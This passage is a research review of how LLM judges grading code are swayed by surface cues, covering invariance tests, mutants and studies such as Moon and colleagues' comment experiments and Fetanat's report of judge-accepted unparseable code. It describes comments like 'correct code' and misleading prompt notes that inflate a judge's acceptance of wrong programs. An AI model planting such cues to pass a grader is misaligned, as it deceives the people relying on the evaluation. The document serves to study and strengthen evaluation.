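Ordinary data may contain few such cases, so McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) constructed them for language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models assume a premise implies any hypothesis made of the same words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. They used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs in which such shortcuts give the right answer half the time.

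Four models trained on the large dataset MNLI did well on its own test set. They were also nearly perfect on examples where the word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would get 50%. BERT, the best of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped who did what to whom. The training data partly explain this, since 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. A dataset of student programs could be just as lopsided if most of the programs that use the task's words also work.

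Overlap is also a problem in short-answer grading, because a student can repeat the question's words without answering it. Asked what the pop operation does to a stack, a student might write "The pop operation is an operation on the stack." In *Learning to Grade Short Answer Questions*, Mohler, Bunescu and Mihalcea (2011) removed the question's words from both the student's answer and the reference answer before comparing them, a step they called question demoting. When measuring overlap in code, it similarly helps to drop the words that nearly every submission to a problem contains, such as those in a message the program has to print, and keep the words programmers chose freely.

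An overlap-only classifier also provides a baseline for how well a judge could do by matching words alone. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) graded search passages on three collections using only BM25, a measure of word overlap. Agreement with human assessors was between −0.05 and 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging one passage at a time, reached 0.52 to 0.62, so counting query words can't account for its agreement with the assessors.

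Another result from the same study is a reason not to read too much into BM25's failure. Agichtein and colleagues had an LLM write short programs for each query, and these programs, which mostly match words and patterns, reached 0.48 to 0.65. For a query about when the Salvation Army was founded, one program searches for 1865 and 1878. Neither year is in the query, so a measure of overlap with the query would not count them. A judge of code could rely on similar cues, for example by accepting any shortest-path program that imports a priority queue, and an overlap-only classifier would miss this shortcut.

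### Whether the judge uses the cue

A successful baseline shows that a cue exists in the data, but it doesn't show whether a model with the full input relies on that cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that Srikanth and Rudinger raised this question for language inference in 2022. The answer seems to depend a good deal on how the model was trained.

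Xu and Gao found a cue that GPT-4.1 largely ignored. The benchmark's method of inserting errors unintentionally made one agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is 99.7% accurate. GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8%, and it lost about 4 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Judges that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change.

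The models that failed on HANS had learned from labelled data that rewarded relying on word overlap, and later models trained the same way still have the problem. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. A training method designed to remove shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54%, though results varied widely between runs. The fine-tuned baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as implied, when only half are. So a judge fine-tuned on execution verdicts deserves more suspicion than one that is only prompted.

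Prompted models can also rely on shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight LLMs on language inference items that none of them could have seen in training. Some items followed MNLI's style, including words that hint at the answer, and others avoided the best-known cues. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). Within the MNLI-style items, deleting the nouns cut the models' scores by 11 to 28 points less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier got right than on those it got wrong. This difference was clear for seven of the eight models.

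With the text intact, the same models scored 93% to 98% on the items without the usual cues. Evidently they could draw the inference without those cues, and relied on cues more when they lacked the information they needed. The exact figures are uncertain because the new items were easy and most had a single annotator, but the direction was the same for all eight models.

If LLM judges of code behave the same way, overlap should matter most for programs the judge can't follow, such as long ones or solutions to hard problems. An average over a whole dataset could show almost no effect even if the effect on the hardest submissions is large. Researchers should measure how false acceptance changes with overlap separately for easy and hard problems, and plan for enough wrong programs in both groups.

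## Changing the wording while the program's behaviour stays the same

To isolate the effect of shared wording, a researcher can change a program's wording without changing its behaviour and have the judge grade both versions. The problem, the programmer and the logic are the same in both, so a consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the wording.

### The invariance test

Renaming a variable, adding a comment and inserting a function that nothing calls all leave a program's outputs unchanged. A judge of correctness should therefore give the same verdict before and after such an edit. The test has four steps:

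1. Edit the program automatically, so that a renamed variable changes everywhere it occurs.
2. Run both versions on the same inputs and discard any pair whose outputs differ.
3. Grade both versions with the same prompt, in separate conversations.
4. Count the verdicts that changed, keeping correct and wrong programs apart and noting the direction of each change.

For a wrong program, step 2 requires the same wrong outputs, because an edit could introduce a second bug into a program that already fails. Compiling both versions isn't enough. Take this function:

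```
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total
```

If a tool renames `total` everywhere except in the last line, Python still compiles the file, and the function crashes only when something calls it. A judge would be right to reject that version. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* uses a stricter check than compilation. It parses both versions and confirms that the syntax trees differ only in the names. It also excludes programs whose names can affect what they do, such as one that looks up a variable by a string containing its name.

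An LLM judge can change its verdict when it grades the same input again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured this for LLMs that apply a safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning added only 1.1 percentage points, so a raw count would have shown about 8% of verdicts changing, mostly by chance. Claude Haiku changed only 0.7% of its verdicts on a rerun, and the rewriting added 3.6 points, so most of its changes came from the rewriting. An invariance test should therefore also grade the unedited programs twice, to measure how many verdicts change by chance.

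The direction of the changes also helps, because chance should move about as many verdicts one way as the other. Suppose an edit turns b rejections of wrong programs into acceptances and c acceptances into rejections, out of n wrong programs. The change in the false acceptance rate and its standard error are

$$\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

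With n = 200, b = 30 and c = 6, false acceptance rises by 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18. Comparing two separate groups of 200 programs, with false acceptance rates of 37% and 49%, would give an interval from about 2 to 22. Grading the same programs twice is more precise because the differences between programs cancel out. But if an edit moves 20 verdicts in each direction, Δ is zero even though 40 verdicts changed, so the results should also include the total number of changed verdicts, next to the rerun rate.

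A judge that accepts everything passes any invariance test, because its verdict never changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a test kit for LLM judges, therefore combines meaning-preserving edits with rewrites that should reverse the verdict, which for code means inserting bugs.

### Six edits in five languages

Moon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on LLM judges of code. They first released their study in May 2025 and published it in March 2026. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they took 200 problems from a beginners' programming contest, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem, or 2,000 programs in all. The wrong solutions all gave wrong answers, so none of them failed merely by being slow or not compiling. After removing the original comments, Moon and colleagues made six kinds of edit:

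- a comment at the top with only the words "correct code"
- a comment crediting an expert and promising that the code works
- a comment crediting a beginner and warning that it may not
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random 24-letter strings in place of the variable and parameter names
- an unused function, taken from a solution to another problem

Six judges read the task text and the program, explained their reasoning and answered "correct" or "incorrect". They were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Gemini 2.0 Flash; and the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

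Adding the comment "correct code" to a program made judges more lenient in all 60 combinations of judge, language and correctness. For example, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%. Comments that misdescribed the program made judges stricter in all but one combination, and cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

This table gives the Python results. Each cell shows the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, followed by the percentage of wrong programs that it accepted.

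| Judge | Original | "Correct code" comment | Random names | Misdescribing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 87.3 / 44.6 | 60.5 / 17.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2 / 7.3 | 53.7 / 14.8 | 43.0 / 10.0 | 17.2 / 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
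| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 18.1 | 24.5 / 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 / 5.3 | 46.4 / 28.2 | 19.0 / 7.2 | 2.0 / 1.0 |

Overall accuracy hides most of this, because each edit raised accuracy on one group of programs, correct or wrong, nearly as much as it lowered it on the other. Averaged over both groups of Python programs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.9% on the originals, 71.6% with the "correct code" comment and 71.5% with the misdescribing comments.

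The comments about the author had smaller effects. A whole sentence in which an expert guaranteed the result moved most judges less than the two-word label did, even though both claim that the code works. Comments crediting a beginner made judges stricter in 95% of the combinations, by 5.6 points on average. In the examples that Moon and colleagues examined, judges misled by praise often reasoned soundly about the code and then gave a verdict that didn't follow from that reasoning, while judges misled by a false description repeated it as a reason to reject the program.

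Each cell covers only about 200 programs, so a change of two or three points in a single cell could be chance. Moon and colleagues checked most of the edits only by compiling the programs, but a faulty renaming tool can't explain their results, because it would break correct programs and give judges good reason to reject them, whereas acceptance mostly went up.

### What renaming and unused code did

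Replacing names with random letters raised acceptance in 80% of the combinations. If judges rewarded names taken from the task text, acceptance should have fallen. The result doesn't rule out an overlap effect, though, because besides removing any shared words, the edit also makes the names meaningless and most of them much longer.

The length of the new names seems to matter a good deal. Moon and colleagues repeated the renaming on Python programs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using random names of 1 to 48 letters. The judge was stricter with one-letter names than with the original names, but more lenient with names of two or more letters, and this leniency grew with length. One-letter and two-letter names remove the task's vocabulary equally well, so the loss of overlap can't explain why the verdicts moved in opposite directions.

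Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Long random names may instead make the code harder to follow, so the judge misses the bug. One of their examples fits this second explanation, because the judge's reasoning about a renamed program was wrong.

There may not have been much overlap to remove. Contest programmers like short names, and the program that Moon and colleagues use as an illustration has variables called `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. Their result therefore shows that names affect verdicts, but it is weak evidence about the effect of names borrowed from the task.

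Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%, and 89% of correct ones, up from 80%. The additions made the programs more than five times as long, so length may explain the higher acceptance rates. Overlap with the task text is unlikely to explain them, because code from an unrelated problem mostly adds words that the task text doesn't contain.

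### Asking the judge to write tests

A natural remedy is to have the judge work through concrete cases. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test inputs with expected outputs, then gave it those tests with the task and the program. The judge reasoned about what the program would output, but the code was never run.

The bias persisted with the test-writing prompt. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct Python programs by 8.1 points and of wrong ones by 6.7, while random names raised acceptance by 5.7 and 7.4 points respectively. The prompt helped more against comments that misdescribed the code, whose effect on correct programs shrank from 10.8 points to 3.3. On wrong programs, the average effect of the six edits roughly halved, from 8.4 points to 4.1.

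Average accuracy on the unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, because the judge rejected many more correct ones. The judge wrote tests but did not run them. It may have predicted some outputs wrongly, or written tests with wrong expected answers.

Moon and colleagues found that a model specialised in code was also swayed. Code Llama 34B, from 2023, accepted 79% of the wrong Python programs without the "correct code" comment and 98% with it.

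### Large effects from tiny changes in distance

With its line break, the comment `# correct code` is 15 characters long. Adding it changes the edit distance between program and task text by at most 15. If the task text has 1,200 characters and the program stays shorter than that, NED changes by at most

$$\frac{15}{1{,}200}=0.0125$$

GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on Python rose by 12.1 points after the edit, although the distance, rounded to two decimals, would be practically the same before and after.

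Word containment is no better as a warning. Most task texts contain neither "correct" nor "code", so the comment slightly lowers containment while making the judge more lenient. The misdescribing comments will often have added words shared with the task, because Moon and colleagues told the model that wrote them to include at least one or two terms from the problem description, but the judges still became stricter. They evidently responded to what the comments meant, and any reward for the shared words was too small to offset this.

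### Changing the prompt around fixed code

Text outside the program can have a similar effect. *Bias in the Loop* used the 5,352 response pairs in CodeJudgeBench and, without changing the responses, added a note to the prompt describing the two candidates. The note always targeted the response shown first. One note called the first response a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. Another called the first confident in tone and the second hesitant. The study added these notes whether or not they were true. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the first response was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong.

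The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code, chose the first program in the code generation task, in percent.

| Note about the first program | When it was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 55.7 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 83.2 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4 | 27.9 |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program about 92% of the time whether or not it worked. But even without a note, this judge was barely better than guessing, so it had little skill to counter the note's influence. Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, was a better judge and was swayed less. The "refined revision" note made it choose the first program about 9 percentage points more often when that program was correct and 10 points more often when it was wrong. According to the study, Qwen3-4B answered in the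 required format for only about 44% of inputs, so its accuracy may reflect an unrepresentative part of the data.

*Bias in the Loop* also reports figures for a GPT judge, but they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Across 11 notes and three tasks, all 33 changes in the GPT judge's overall accuracy match Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. For example, a note naming a well-known model as the source of the correct unit test lowers both judges' accuracy by 14.95 points. Two different models would not produce 33 identical changes by chance, so the GPT figures probably contain an error.

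The remaining evidence comes from two small models. Their results show that a judge can base its grade on a description of a program instead of the program itself, which matters for anyone who includes chat logs in the prompt. How often a strong judge would do this is still unknown from these results.

### A test in which added comments made no difference

*The effort halo*, an undated article by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports the opposite result for comments. The judge scores a patch (a proposed change to existing software) from 0 to 1 against a checklist of requirements that another model writes for each task. Faros AI took patches that had failed their tests, changed only the comments and confirmed that the executable code was identical.

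Adding neutral comments and comments that repeated the task's language lowered the average score by about 0.009. Comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete raised it by 0.003, and removing the original comments lowered it by 0.006. Faros AI couldn't distinguish any of these changes from zero. In a further test on 149 failed Python patches, Faros AI added logging, error handling and professional-sounding comments, and the average score fell by 0.05, mostly because of checklist items about staying within the scope of the task.

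The same data show why an experiment is useful. Among the models that wrote the patches, those with unexpectedly high scores also tended to write more comments (a correlation of 0.50) and more logging (0.71). From a regression alone, one could easily have concluded that the comments raised the scores. Faros AI suspects the code's overall structure instead, though it reached that view by ruling out other causes and hasn't tested it directly.

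Several differences could explain why comments mattered for Moon and colleagues and not here:

- A checklist directs the judge to particular requirements, while a single question about correctness leaves more room for a general impression.
- A comment is a small part of a patch to a large project, but a prominent part of a short contest program.
- The judges may be newer. The patches came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the article doesn't name the judges.

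The checklist seems the most promising explanation because it would also account for the penalty on unneeded additions. It would be easy to test by giving Moon and colleagues' programs to one judge with and without a checklist. The Faros AI result is also narrower because it covers only failed patches, so it can't show whether comments cause false rejections.

### Results on newer models

The models that Moon and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated their full test on judges from 2026. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran the closest retest in *Solver to System*. They took 32 Python programs that simulate physical systems such as heat flow, made a physically invalid version of each, and asked models which versions were valid. In some conditions they replaced the comments with ones from a program for a different type of equation, or replaced the names with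 uninformative placeholders.

Gemini 3.7 Flash performed consistently under these edits. At its high reasoning setting, it judged 93% of programs correctly just by reading them. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent. With reasoning turned off and misleading comments in the code, it recognised only 25% of the valid programs, even when it could run them. Berman and colleagues caution that the two models differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to reasoning alone. Their judges also had no task text, so a misleading comment could misinform them about the program's purpose, whereas a judge with the problem statement can check the comment against it.

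Recent models can also lose accuracy when variables are renamed. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short programs output. GPT-5.2 got 99.24% right on the original programs and about 76.4% with the variables renamed. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the originals and lost less. Grading is a different task, but a judge has to do something similar to check a program by reading it.

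It is reasonable to expect smaller effects from the best current judges than Moon and colleagues found, but unwise to assume there are none. A user can test for an effect with a few hundred programs and two grades for each.

### Task names against neutral names

None of these experiments isolates overlap with the task text. Doing so requires names that differ in whether they occur in the task but are otherwise as similar as possible. Take the earlier task "Return the longest word in the string text." and three versions of its solution:

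```
def longest_word(text): return max(text.split(), key=len)
def biggest_term(body): return max(body.split(), key=len)
def function_one(arg1): return max(arg1.split(), key=len)
```

All three versions have the same length and behave identically, but only the first shares any words with the task once keywords are removed. Of the other two, the version with synonyms keeps roughly the same meaning, and the version with placeholders does not.

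Changing `max` to `min` in each line gives three wrong programs, which return the shortest word. If the judge accepts the wrong program more often with task names than with synonyms, the shared words are the likely cause. If it accepts those two versions equally often but the placeholder version less often, it is responding to meaningful names rather than overlap. The wrong programs are the clearer test because descriptive names can legitimately help a judge follow a correct program.

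Some practical points:

- If the task prescribes a function name, that name has to stay, because a judge could rightly reject a program without it. The researcher can still rename the variables.
- The tests have to call the function by its new name.
- An LLM can suggest synonyms, but it needs a list of the task's words to avoid, or it will probably choose them. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, uses LLM-written names because random strings could cause errors just by looking unnatural.
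- The sample should include hard problems, which the beginners' contest used by Moon and colleagues lacked.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* comes closest to this test. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a description matches a piece of code. The code keeps its original names or has them replaced with similar names, placeholders such as `var0`, or names from unrelated code. Performance generally fell when the names were misleading or less informative, and neither prompt changes nor further training removed the problem.

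But the large models it tested are old, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Its mismatched pairs also combine code with a random description, and the models rejected all of them when the code kept its original names. A grader faces a harder case, in which the program attempts the right task and gets it slightly wrong. The study also didn't choose the new names by whether they appear in the description, so task words still need to be compared with synonyms.

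### The task restated as a comment

A comment can add overlap without touching the names. Each of these would go above the wrong program that returns the shortest word:

```
# Return the longest word in the string text.
# Gives back whichever term has most letters.
# This file uses spaces and keeps lines tidy.
```

Of the three equally long comments, one repeats the task text, one paraphrases it without sharing any words, and one is irrelevant. Comparing the repeated text with the paraphrase isolates the effect of shared wording. Comparing the paraphrase with the irrelevant comment shows whether a description of the right behaviour sways the judge when the code doesn't implement it. Repeating the task text raises the containment of five-word sequences from 0 to 4/14, or 0.29, while the other two comments leave it at 0.

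Researchers have run parts of this test. Faros AI added comments to failed patches, some of them using the task's language, and found no measurable effect on the scores. But the reported figure combines these with neutral comments, which could partly hide an effect of the repeated wording. Moon and colleagues tested comments that shared words with the task but described the wrong behaviour. Neither study compares an exact restatement with a paraphrase.

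### A submission that only repeats the task

The most extreme version has overlap and nothing else:

```
# Return the longest word in the string text.
def longest_word(text):
    pass
```

The function does nothing, and every word in it apart from Python's keywords comes from the task. It should fail the tests, but the researcher needs to confirm that, because an empty function can pass weak tests. A judge that accepts such a submission has a serious problem.

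Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, ran this kind of control on German law exams. Three LLM judges scored each essay from 0 to 100 against a reference solution, and the median was the final score. Answers that only repeated the facts of the case and solutions to a different case both scored 0, while the reference solutions scored 100. The reference made grading easier because the judges could check each answer against it for missing content. None of the code studies above includes this control.

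Most judges will probably notice an empty function, so passing this control is weak evidence that overlap has no effect. Borrowing the other control from Zubaer and colleagues makes the test harder. The researcher takes a working program for a different task, renames everything in it with words from the present task and puts the task text above it as a comment. For example, a program that counts vowels would be renamed `longest_word`. The resulting code is complete and plausible and overlaps heavily with the task, but it solves the wrong problem. A judge can reject it only by working out what the code does. The test requires one extra grade per task.

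## Changing the program's behaviour while the wording stays nearly the same

A sensitivity test reverses the invariance test. The researcher inserts one small bug into a working program, so that it fails while its overlap with the task text hardly changes. A judge that reads the code should switch from acceptance to rejection, whereas one that only matches words should grade both versions about the same.

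### One bug and one harmless edit

Take the task "Return the numbers in the list nums that are above limit." and three programs:

```
def above(nums, limit): return [n for n in nums if n > limit]
def above(nums, limit): return [n for n in nums if n >= limit]
def above(nums, limit): return [n for n in nums if limit < n]
```

The program with `n > limit` is correct. The one with `n >= limit` is wrong because it also returns numbers equal to the limit. The one with `limit < n` only swaps the two sides of the comparison, so it behaves the same as the correct program. All three contain the same words, so their word containment is the same, and the extra `=` changes NED by less than 0.02.

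In software testing, a mutant is a program with a deliberately inserted bug, used to check whether a test suite detects bugs. Here the judge takes the place of the test suite. *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) was an early application of this idea to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used HumanEval-X, which extends HumanEval to six programming languages.

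The harmless edit is a control. A judge may reject a mutant because the code looks unusual or because the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, and without a control these rejections would count as bug detection. In the contest study by Amin and colleagues, DeepSeek noticeably lowered its score on 27 of 180 harmless edits, and Claude on only 1 of 129.

### Scoring the pairs

Plain accuracy is a poor score for this test. With one correct program and one mutant per pair, a judge that accepts everything gets 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. It is better to count a pair as right only if the judge accepts the original and rejects the mutant:

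$$S=\frac{\text{pairs with the original accepted and the mutant rejected}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A judge that always accepts or always rejects now scores 0%, and one that flips a coin scores 25%. If the judge must also accept the harmless edit, the coin-flipping score falls to 12.5%.

The margin between the two rejection rates is also worth reporting, for programs whose original version the judge accepted:

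$$M=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{bug})-P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harmless edit})$$

If a judge accepts 200 originals, then rejects 150 of their mutants and 40 of the harmless edits, it has caught 75% of the bugs but also rejected 20% of the bug-free programs, a margin of 55 percentage points. With a judge that returns probabilities, the researcher can compare how far the score drops after the mutation and after the harmless edit, and should count ties as half.

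### Making sure the bug is a bug

Every mutant has to fail at least one test, and every harmless edit has to pass them all. The `>=` bug shows up only when the list contains a number equal to the limit, so tests without such a case will miss it.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) uses such gaps. It asks an LLM for a mutant that passes a problem's basic tests, and counts the attempt as successful only if the mutant fails at least one hidden test. Bugs that ordinary tests miss would also be hard cases for a judge.

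Some edits that look like bugs don't change the program's behaviour. For example, replacing `len(text) > 0` with `len(text) != 0` has no effect because a length is never negative. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no procedure can always decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the original, although equivalent mutants are usually rare.

Asking an LLM to sort the mutants is risky. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examined a model's wrong answers on C and Java mutants. In one type of error, the model considered each statement in isolation and overlooked what earlier code had guaranteed. In 19 other cases, it missed that two expressions always give the same value. A judge could easily make the same errors, and the labels would then be wrong on the same programs that the judge gets wrong.

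### Judge scores against log-probability

Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, compared two ways of grading HumanEval-X programs without running them. In one, an LLM judge gives the program a quality score. The other doesn't ask for a grade at all. It measures how probable the model finds the code as a continuation of the task text. A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it, and the log-probability of a program c for a task t adds up the logarithms:

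$$\log P(c\mid t)=\sum_i \log P(c_i\mid t,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

The judges, particularly the larger ones, did well on model-generated programs. But they failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally mutated ones. Log-probability did worse on the generated programs, yet it consistently separated the benchmark's own solutions from their mutants.

Log-probability suits such pairs partly because the tokens before the edit cancel out. Suppose the model gives `>` a probability of 0.6 and `>=` a probability of 0.05 at the same point in the program. Everything before that point is identical, so the difference between the two totals is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, plus any change in the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Two independently written programs differ in most of their tokens and usually in length, and every additional token lowers the total, so the difference between their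 totals is a much weaker sign of which one works.

Fedrushkov and colleagues conclude that judges capture semantic correctness while log-probability captures local structural consistency. The claim about judges seems too strong, because they couldn't distinguish a program with a bug from a correct one. A more cautious reading is that their scores reflected whether a program was a sensible attempt at the task. This would be enough to sort generated programs if many of the failures were badly wrong.

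HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021, so a model may assign them a high log-probability because they were in its training data. It may also assign higher log-probability to common code. Programmers seldom write `limit < n` in such a filter, so the harmless edit above would probably lower the log-probability too. Detecting bugs with log-probability therefore requires controls as much as detecting them with a judge does.

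### Did GPT-4 understand the code it accepted?

Crupi and colleagues used both mutants and harmless rewrites to test whether correct acceptances came from understanding or chance. They took 332 working programs, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. For each program, they randomly picked a mutant generated by a tool that edits code by matching text patterns.

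They then wrote an equivalent version of each program by hand. They turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped the two branches of an `if` statement, reordered independent statements, or negated a boolean variable and adjusted the code that used it. If none of these was possible, they renamed a variable or, as a last resort, added a statement with no effect.

| Judge and language | Mutants rejected | Harmless rewrites rejected | Margin in points |
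|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | at least 88% | 21% | at least 67 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 97% | 36% | 61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | at least 88% | 46% | at least 42 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | at least 88% | 54% | at least 34 |

GPT-3.5-turbo rejected more than half of the harmless Python rewrites, all of which came from programs it had accepted, so its good results on the mutants don't show that it is a good judge. GPT-4-turbo did better, but on Python it judged both edited versions correctly for at most 64% of the programs. Crupi and colleagues credit GPT-4-turbo with some understanding of code, and its margin over GPT-3.5-turbo supports that view.

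Some design details could change these margins. Crupi and colleagues don't describe grading the unedited programs a second time, so some of the rejected rewrites may reflect a judge that gives different verdicts on identical input. They also don't describe running tests on the mutants, and the judge would have received credit for wrongly rejecting any mutant that still worked. On the other hand, rewriting a loop changes far more text than inserting a bug usually does. If judges react to the size of an edit, a smaller rewrite would have caused fewer false rejections and widened the margin.

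GPT-4-turbo caught nearly all of these mutants, even though in the main part of the same study it accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of such false acceptances across all eight of their judges. In 37% the judge had missed a bug. In another 32% it had not been given other code that the function needed, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. Inserting a bug into a program that the judge has already accepted mostly avoids the last two problems, so the detection rate is probably higher for mutants than for programmers' own errors.

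The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Fedrushkov and colleagues, whose judges failed on minimal mutants. The two studies used different programs and mutants, and a text-pattern tool can produce conspicuous damage. Crupi and colleagues also had their judges reason step by step before answering. Without a direct comparison, it's hard to know which of these differences mattered most. Researchers should at least report detection separately for each type of bug, because a single rate depends heavily on which bugs were included.

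### Programs that cannot run

An extra closing bracket is about the smallest possible bug, but it stops a Python program from running. Fetanat (2026, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*) found this error by accident while repeating an earlier evaluation on 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP.

The programs came from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it with further reinforcement learning. One version had earned its rewards from execution tests, the other from a strong LLM judge. In the original run, fewer than 1% of the answers from each model were invalid, meaning that they contained no code or code that Python's parser rejects. In the second run the base model stayed at 0.40%, but the test-trained version rose to 63.04% and the judge-trained version went from 0.42% to 66.90%. Nearly all of the invalid answers from the judge-trained version had an unmatched or mismatched closing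 bracket, as in this line:

```
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

The strong judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 60.56% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers and 83.35% of its valid ones. More than half of the answers the judge accepted from that version could not run.

The headline score barely moved. The judge-based Pass@32 of the judge-trained version was 96.67% in the first run and 93.95% in the second, a fall of less than three points. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem succeeds, and here success meant that the judge accepted it. If a model has written n answers to a problem and the judge accepts c of them, the estimate for that problem is

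$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random are all rejected. Suppose the judge accepts 100 of 128 answers. Only 28 are rejected, so any 32 answers must include an accepted one and Pass@32 is 1. If the judge accepts only 13 of the 128, Pass@32 is still 0.98. A judge could therefore reject most of the broken programs and barely lower this score.

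In the second run, with a single attempt per problem, the judge's scores were 84.12% for the base model and 68.10% for the judge-trained version. At 128 attempts, this 16-point gap shrank to 0.71 points, with an interval that included zero, but execution tests still showed a gap of 15.91 points. The failure therefore comes partly from the judge and partly from the choice of score, so a sensitivity test should count verdicts on individual programs.

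Fetanat also ran a controlled bug-insertion test, adding one surplus bracket to 13,404 of the base model's answers. This lowered the judge's acceptance rate from 84.1% to 60.2%. Random changes of verdict can't explain the drop, because regrading the original answers reproduced 99.9% of the verdicts. The brackets evidently affected some verdicts, but the judge still accepted most of the programs that contained one. Many of the original answers were already wrong, so the test shows how often the judge accepts a program with a fatal error rather than how often its verdict changes when a correct program is made wrong.

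The prompt may help explain why the judge accepted invalid answers. It showed a reference solution beside the answer and required a single character, 1 or 0, with no reasoning. A program with one extra bracket can be nearly identical to the reference, so this overlap may have contributed. The prompt also asked whether the answer was "correct" without mentioning that it had to run, so the judge may have forgiven a bracket as a typo. Remarks around the code don't explain the acceptances. Such remarks were rare, and the judge accepted invalid answers less often when they were present.

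A smaller, 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted only 30.4% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers. Its Pass@32 for that version fell by about 16 points between the runs, so a larger judge is not necessarily more sensitive to every bug.

The evidence comes from one incident with an unknown cause. Fetanat had no checksums to confirm that the model files were the same in both runs, and didn't blame the training method or claim that the models were gaming the judge. The strong judge graded the two runs at different times, which could account for some of the small change in its score. Both judges are Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, well behind current ones. The execution scores are also lower than they should be, because the MBPP prompts left out the function names that the tests expected. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the base model's Pass@128 on MBPP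 rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

The syntax check is still worth using, because it takes almost no compute and needs no tests. Fetanat recommends publishing the share of answers that parse beside every judge-based score. Requiring answers to parse as well as pass the judge lowered Pass@1 by 0.19 points for the base model and by 40.51 points for the judge-trained version. The check does not catch code that parses but gives wrong answers. With the check in place, the judge-trained version still had a Pass@128 of 66.51%, against 28.27% under execution tests.

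### A sound program for the wrong task

The opposite control changes the task and leaves the program as it is. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included such pairs in AXIOM, a method for building test sets for judges. AXIOM grades programs from 0 to 5 by how much work they need before use. A program that needs no work scores 5, one with a small functional bug scores 2, and one that is quicker to rewrite than to repair scores 0.

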